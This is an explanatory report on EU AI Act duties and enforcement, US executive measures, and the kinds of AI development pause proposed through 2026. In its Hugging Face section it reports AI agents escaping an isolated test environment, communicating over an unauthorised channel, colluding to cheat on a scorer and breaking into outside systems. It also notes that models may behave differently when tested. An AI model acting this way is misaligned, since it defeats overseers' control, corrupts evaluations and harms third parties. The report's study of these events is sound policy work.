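# AI regulation in the European Union and the United States, and why governments adopt or reject pauses in AI development

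## Terms, stages of development and kinds of pause

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through the AI Act, a statute that entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to investigate companies that supply general-purpose AI models, order them to correct breaches and fine them. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

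In early December 2026 the United States had no general federal AI statute and relied on persuasion and presidential powers. In the first week of June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gives the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). By late July the government had also invoked national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers. Both companies complied voluntarily until officials reversed the orders, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. It is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise to a government that no statute requires companies to make or keep.

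Binding American rules come mostly from the states. California had passed an AI law by December 2025 and New York was about to follow, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). Congress could override such laws with federal law, which is called federal preemption.

Whether either government can stop a model depends on what its rules cover and at what stage of the model's life cycle they apply.

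### What a rule covers

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, which are made by a handful of developers. The AI Act uses a wider category, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The Act classes the most capable GPAI models as having systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and places extra duties on their makers. It also distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system in its own work, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot it bought.

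Lawmakers usually identify the models they worry about using a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10^26.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that training thresholds will remain effective. A system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and a training threshold measures neither. They propose regulating the large companies that build frontier AI rather than particular models or uses, as American law does in finance and insurance. Such rules could cover a developer's conduct before any product exists.

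### Four stages at which a rule can apply

Training begins with pretraining, the longest and most expensive part, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large dataset. Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company, including for research on later models, before or without public release. At release, outsiders gain access. In EU law, "placing on the market" means first making a model or system available in the EU, and it triggers most AI Act duties. In the last stage, deployers and the public use the system.

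A rule on release leaves the first two stages largely unrestricted. If a government forbids a developer to release a model until it passes a safety test, the developer can still finish training the model, use it to write code and run experiments for a successor, and then train the successor. The ban reduces the developer's revenue, which over a long period would limit what it can spend on training. Meanwhile, its models keep improving without customers or regulators seeing the progress.

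The gap matters more as AI does more of the research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems developing more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet do this but might in the near future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in the same month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That help comes from models the company uses internally, whether or not outsiders can buy them.

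The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code, began at the internal stage. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on virtual computers meant to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks alone, got round the isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and entered Hugging Face's systems. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports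 in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the channel between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those points.

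A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the main model. Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published on 30 November, would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Other researchers would reverse the release rule by stopping the training of the next generation of models while letting customers keep using existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary group propose that governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models and permit chips that can only run approved models.

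### Six things called a pause

A development pause is a temporary halt or enforced delay in training frontier models or in using them to build successors. Pacing is a looser term for slowing capability gains without stopping all work. Industry leaders who favour a slowdown tend to prefer the term "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that requested the technical and political means to set the pace but did not request a halt, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Press reports conflate these positions and also use "pause" for at least six arrangements that stop different things.

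A fixed-length moratorium stops a defined activity, usually training above some level, for every developer it covers. Governments impose it or developers agree to it. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. The drawback of a fixed length is that the moratorium ends on schedule even if nobody has learnt to control the models by then.

Some drafters therefore end the pause at an event instead of a date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

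In American politics, "moratorium" also has a second, unrelated meaning. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) is about a proposal to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years. The measure would have restricted state lawmakers but not developers.

A halt triggered by a capability or safety test has no set length. Work proceeds until a model reaches a defined level of ability, and the developer may not then advance or deploy it until it has evidence that the model is safe. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint scheme of this kind in Amodei's earlier proposals. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed another, whose first threshold depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models on a common scale, it suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a score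 for how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Much depends on whether a company or a public agency judges the evidence, and on whether anybody can judge it well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a pass could give a dangerous programme official approval, Common Dreams reports. The objection is serious because a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. But it is a stronger argument against approving models on weak evidence than against the trigger itself, because a regulator could treat an inconclusive test as a failure.

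During a waiting period between models, a developer does not use a finished model for research to make its successors more capable. Older models and human researchers can continue that research, and the developer can keep selling its models. The waiting period is both a pacing tool and a narrow development pause, and it ends after a set time. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period for itself in November 2026, and Amodei wants the law to initially require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

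Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay that the shorter period would produce. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full RSI from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while Amodei's legislative figures of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540. Both totals are probably too high, because some progress would continue during the waits. Anthropic's rule exempts safety, alignment and security research, and the company itself decides what separates that research from capability work, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

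A release hold delays or suspends access to a finished model without restricting further development. The American government's blocking of Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 was a release hold that officials imposed and then ended by reversing their orders. On its face, the review in the June executive order ends automatically after 30 days. A company can also hold back its own model. In June 2026 Anthropic was supplying Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small number of vetted organisations, according to Channels TV. Such a hold can protect the public from misuse of the model, but not from an accident during the developer's own tests.

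An emergency shutdown stops a model that is already running. The developer can order it, or a government can if the law allows it. Soares reports that American lawmakers have proposed that developers build in a "kill switch" for severe risks. The shutdown should end when someone has found and removed the cause.

The Hugging Face case shows how hard that is to judge. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026 after agents had overloaded an internal service. Its staff rebuilt the service and resumed the cybersecurity tests before they understood what the agents' message channel meant. On 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for completing the rebuild, agents set up a new channel. The second shutdown began on 19 July, more than a week after agents had started using stolen access to Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make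 up a trained model. An off switch can be used only as quickly as the people monitoring the model respond, and it works only on copies the developer controls, not on those already on other people's computers.

When a company delays its own work, it decides what stops and when to start again. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued.

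Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. Some delay therefore probably did occur. METR, which Anthropic admitted as an outside assessor in October, might confirm such dates in future, but Anthropic would still decide when to resume. Rivals also gain while one developer waits, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews.

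### Main steps, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Jurisdiction | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| October 2023 | US | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| December 2023 | EU | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | US (California) | Governor vetoes a frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
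| January 2025 | US | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 2 February 2025 | EU | First AI Act prohibitions apply |
| July 2025 | US | Senate strikes the ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for GPAI providers begin to apply |
| September 2025 | US (California) | Governor signs a frontier AI law, SB 53 |
| December 2025 | US (New York) | Governor signs the RAISE Act |
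| June 2026 | US | Trump signs the order on 30-day reviews before release |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |
| September 2026 | US | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| September 2026 | US | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Grace period ends for machine-readable marking by AI systems already on the market |

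## EU duties for model providers and deployers

The AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. A model is the trained network. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a loan-scoring tool, and contains one or more models. The company that develops a model, the company that builds a system on it, and the company that uses that system all have duties, so three companies can have obligations related to a single loan decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the heaviest duties for systems and barely changed those for models.

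### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality", according to the definition in *Article 51*, an annotated text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions for large models that do one narrow job and for smaller models with broad abilities.

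A systemic risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold are presumed to have these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

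A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated over time. As training runs grow, models that are no longer exceptional exceed it, while better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but the July 2026 text still set it at 10^25. The Commission can also designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold, if it notices the model.

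### Notification can come before training ends

A provider whose model meets the test for high-impact capabilities must tell the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the test or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers buy or reserve computing power long before a large training run starts, so most will know in advance that their model will meet the test.

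The provider can attach arguments to its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties stop when the Commission informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

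### What model providers owe

Every GPAI provider owes the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- technical documentation of the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, which the provider hands to the authorities on request;
- information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, including its capabilities and limitations;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
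- a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before marketing a model there. Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

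For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, marketing or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse. According to The Brussels Times, the dangers the Commission has in mind are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

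Developers must assess and mitigate risks, but none of these four duties sets a capability level at which they must stop. The developer makes the first judgement about whether it has mitigated enough.

### How the Code of Practice helps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 gives companies a way to show that they have met these broad duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Its signatories commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

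Signing is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which takes more work and leaves it less certain of the outcome. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The code carries no such presumption, and the recitals of the Omnibus (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describe the legal effect of codes as limited. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal implementing act. Instead, the Commission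 publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and signatories may rely on a positive assessment. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, but only for the first year, which ended in August 2026.

In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They and the other signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. The wording of the Act partly supports their objection, because developers calculate their own compute, run their own evaluations and keep the technical documents to themselves unless the authorities request them. Since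 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and test it, but it needs the staff and equipment to do so.

### Banned and high-risk systems

Since February 2025, the Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, manipulation that causes significant harm, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it designed the system to generate this material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system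 to generate the material. The Commission had opened an investigation of X under a different law in January 2026, after sexualised images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

High-risk systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the Act's Annex I and already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, and Annex III lists these uses, including hiring, education, policing, border control and credit scoring. Unless its Annex III system profiles people, a provider can argue that the system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

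The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also meet accuracy and security standards, run a quality management system and monitor the system after sale. Before marketing the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. Among the systems on that list, the Omnibus provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

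### What deployers owe

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and give trained people the authority to oversee the system. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if it sees a serious danger, tell the provider about incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that the system is being used.

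Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe who it will affect, how it might harm them, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Banks have usually written a data protection assessment already, and the Omnibus lets them refer to it instead of repeating it.

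Article 50, on transparency, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are talking to a chatbot, deployers must label deepfakes, and generated content must carry marks that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on how to do this.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty of every provider and deployer to train staff in AI. They originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but the law requires no specific level.

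### Which rules apply when, and why the EU postponed some

| Rules | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| GPAI duties for newly marketed models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on content from systems marketed before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
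| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| GPAI duties for models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said in the recitals that it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to appoint national authorities. Without the delay, providers would have had to prove that their systems were accurate and robust enough with no agreed standard for either, and in some member states they would have had no authority to deal with. Consultations had also found that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

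The legislature moved quickly by its own standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. According to the Council of the EU, member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply.

The explanation is fairly convincing, because the EU did not delay the model rules, which did not depend on what was missing. The Code of Practice took the place of standards, and the Commission enforces those rules itself. But people whom an AI system screens for a job or a loan must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections, and the new dates do not guarantee that the standards will exist by then. In the recitals, lawmakers only urge the Commission to have its supporting measures ready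 in due time. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for another delay.

### What falls outside the Act

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it places no deployer duties on people who use AI privately. Two further exclusions matter more for frontier developers, and both are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

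Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A frontier developer might try to claim this exemption for a model it keeps in-house to run experiments, but the word "sole" makes that difficult if the experiments serve products it intends to sell.

Article 2(8) is broader and exempts any research, testing or development activity on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a GPAI model contains a matching exception for models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

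*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a narrow reading of how far the duties apply to training. It says the Act regulates only models that a company places on the EU market, and that research models fall outside it until then. The definition of a provider supports this reading, since a developer becomes a provider by placing its model on the market.

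The Commission reads the Act as also covering a model's development before release. It expects a company to notify it once the company learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it counts development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess. Under either reading, the developer of a model intended for European customers has to prepare for the duties during training in practice, because it cannot later document a training run that it failed to record or undo a theft of the weights that happened before release. The readings differ in effect mainly for a model that the developer never intends to market.

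A provider can have duties under the AI Act even for a model it uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on recital 97 of the Act, under which a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model has no systemic risk.

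A developer might use an unreleased frontier model to write code for its successor. On the broad reading, the model has systemic risk, so the exception for internal use is unavailable and the duties apply. One textual objection is that the recital presupposes that the developer has put a system into service. For a company's own use, the Act defines putting into service as use in the Union, so this condition seems to fail if every user is in California. The developer would also argue that writing code for a successor is development activity under Article 2(8). A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

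The narrow reading looks stronger for a developer that keeps the model entirely outside Europe. It is much weaker if engineers in Dublin or Paris use the model in their daily work. The guidelines do not settle the point, and the European Commission acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from an unreleased research model under test, which is close to the situation Article 2(8) exempts. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly apply, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the test. The Commission has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices, as Uuk reports, citing the news site Rapporteur. Those questions do not prove that the Act covers unreleased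 models, since both companies also sell models in Europe and have duties for those.

### A worked example: an American model in a European bank

Suppose an American developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and will train it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

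For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 180 times the Commission's indicator for a GPAI model and 1.8 times the threshold for presumed systemic risk, but well below the 10^26 in California's law.

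Many models activate only part of the network for each token, and the formula should count only the active parameters. If 40 billion of the 200 billion parameters were active, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply. The Act also counts compute cumulatively, so compute used for later reinforcement learning is added to the estimate.

If all the parameters are active, the run crosses 10^25 floating-point operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through. In a steady 90-day run starting on 1 March 2027, that would be day 50. But the developer cannot wait until then to notify the Commission. If it settles the plan on 1 February, it already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period starts that day.

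In a hypothetical case, a company releases an AI model in the EU on 1 September 2027. A bank then builds a scoring tool on the model and starts using it to judge loan applications in January 2028. The tool is high-risk because credit scoring of individuals is an Annex III use and involves profiling. Because the bank built the tool for its own use, it is both the provider and the deployer.

| Who | What they owe | When |
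|---|---|---|
| Developer | Notify the Commission that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | By 15 February 2027 |
| Developer | Appoint a representative in the EU | Before 1 September 2027 |
| Developer | Technical documentation, information for the bank, copyright policy, public training summary | From 1 September 2027, with the documentation kept current |
| Developer | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | From 1 September 2027 at the latest; during development on the Commission's reading |
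| Developer and bank | Written agreement on the information and technical access the bank needs | Before the bank's launch |
| Bank as provider | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logging, its own conformity assessment and registration | Before launch, with monitoring afterwards |
| Bank as deployer | Fundamental rights impact assessment, with the results sent to the national authority | Before first use |
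| Bank as deployer | Human oversight, monitoring, log-keeping and notice to applicants | Throughout use |
| Bank | Disclosure that applicants are talking to a machine, if the tool includes a chatbot | From first use |

When a bank uses an AI system in a decision to turn someone down, that person can ask the bank to explain the system's part in the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists this right under Article 86.

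If the bank bought a finished scoring product from a software company, that company would take over the provider's duties and the bank would keep the deployer's. If the bank instead used an ordinary chatbot to score customers, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because it had changed the product's purpose. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help the bank with documents and technical access, but the Omnibus removes that duty if the maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A bank should therefore check the terms of use for such an exclusion before it builds anything.

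Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on the bank's own data, would rarely make the bank a model provider. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original training compute, which here is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of additional training. Training on a billion tokens of loan files would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute. Even if the bank passed the threshold, it would have to document only its own changes.

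The launch date matters far more. If the bank put the same tool into service in October 2027, before the high-risk rules apply, it would have none of the high-risk duties in the table until it significantly changed the tool's design. A software company that launched a product before the rules apply could keep selling new copies of it unchanged after December 2027. Data protection law and the developer's duties for the model would still apply. Switching to a newer model would probably count as a significant change, and developers often retire old models, so the bank might not keep its exemption for long.

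## EU enforcement and the power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has four increasingly strong formal powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require changes or the model's removal from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

The European Commission does not have to start with any of these steps. It calls informal technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice", as they were before August 2026. It also does not have to take the steps strictly in order. For example, it can fine a company that gives misleading answers to a first request.

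### Information requests and evaluations

The Commission can request information from a provider without evidence of a breach. It can ask for the documents the provider must already keep and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

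Sources differ on what happens if the company does not answer. The Mondaq briefing suggests that the Commission can fine it immediately. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would first send another request, and could fine the company only for not answering that one. The title of the first requests, "Simple request for information", fits Euractiv's account better. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives this title in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

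The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out what access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), this includes the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own staff have, and more. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logs of what the testers do, since a developer that could read them would learn what the testers were looking for.

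The Commission may appoint outside experts, and the provider can object in writing if it doubts their independence. When the Commission judges independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. The requirement could still complicate appointments, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. METR, for example, worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

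### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

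A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do all three by cutting off access. A bank whose loan-scoring tool depended on the model would then need a replacement. Recall hardly works for a model whose weights anyone can download.

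The article sets an explicit evidence threshold for risk-reduction measures but none for removing a model from the market, a far more severe step. In practice the Commission would still need strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a provider can challenge them in court. A withdrawal without a prior evaluation would be hard to defend unless the breach was obvious.

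The article's provision on ordering compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. To get a frontier developer to improve its security or testing, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first or rely on the threat of a fine.

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, and it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can act sooner in an emergency.

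The August regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, in particular to keep a model off the market. The Commission must have urgent reasons, such as imminent serious harm to health, but it needs only prima facie evidence of a breach, which is enough unless the provider rebuts it. This is the EU's quickest way to block a model, but it may be open to legal challenge. Article 93 does not list interim measures, and a provider could argue that the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the legislature did not grant.

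### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The offence can be a breach of the provider's duties, a failure to supply information or access, or a refusal to carry out a measure. The Commission first sends its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can ask to read the Commission's file, under confidentiality terms. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each formal step it takes restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

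The cap is the higher of two amounts, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the cap is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 7.5% for the company with €200 million.

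The penalty for ignoring an order to withdraw a model is also a fine, so a large developer might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, though none has yet tried this. Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it, €4 billion a year, from one model in the EU. The maximum fine of €600 million would equal about eight weeks of sales from that model. But the Commission could open new proceedings if the developer continued to refuse, and business customers would be reluctant to depend on a model sold unlawfully.

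### The record since 2 August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a spokesman's confirmation the same day. The Mondaq briefing's date of 29 August is therefore wrong. It may come from Henna Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published the post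 that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

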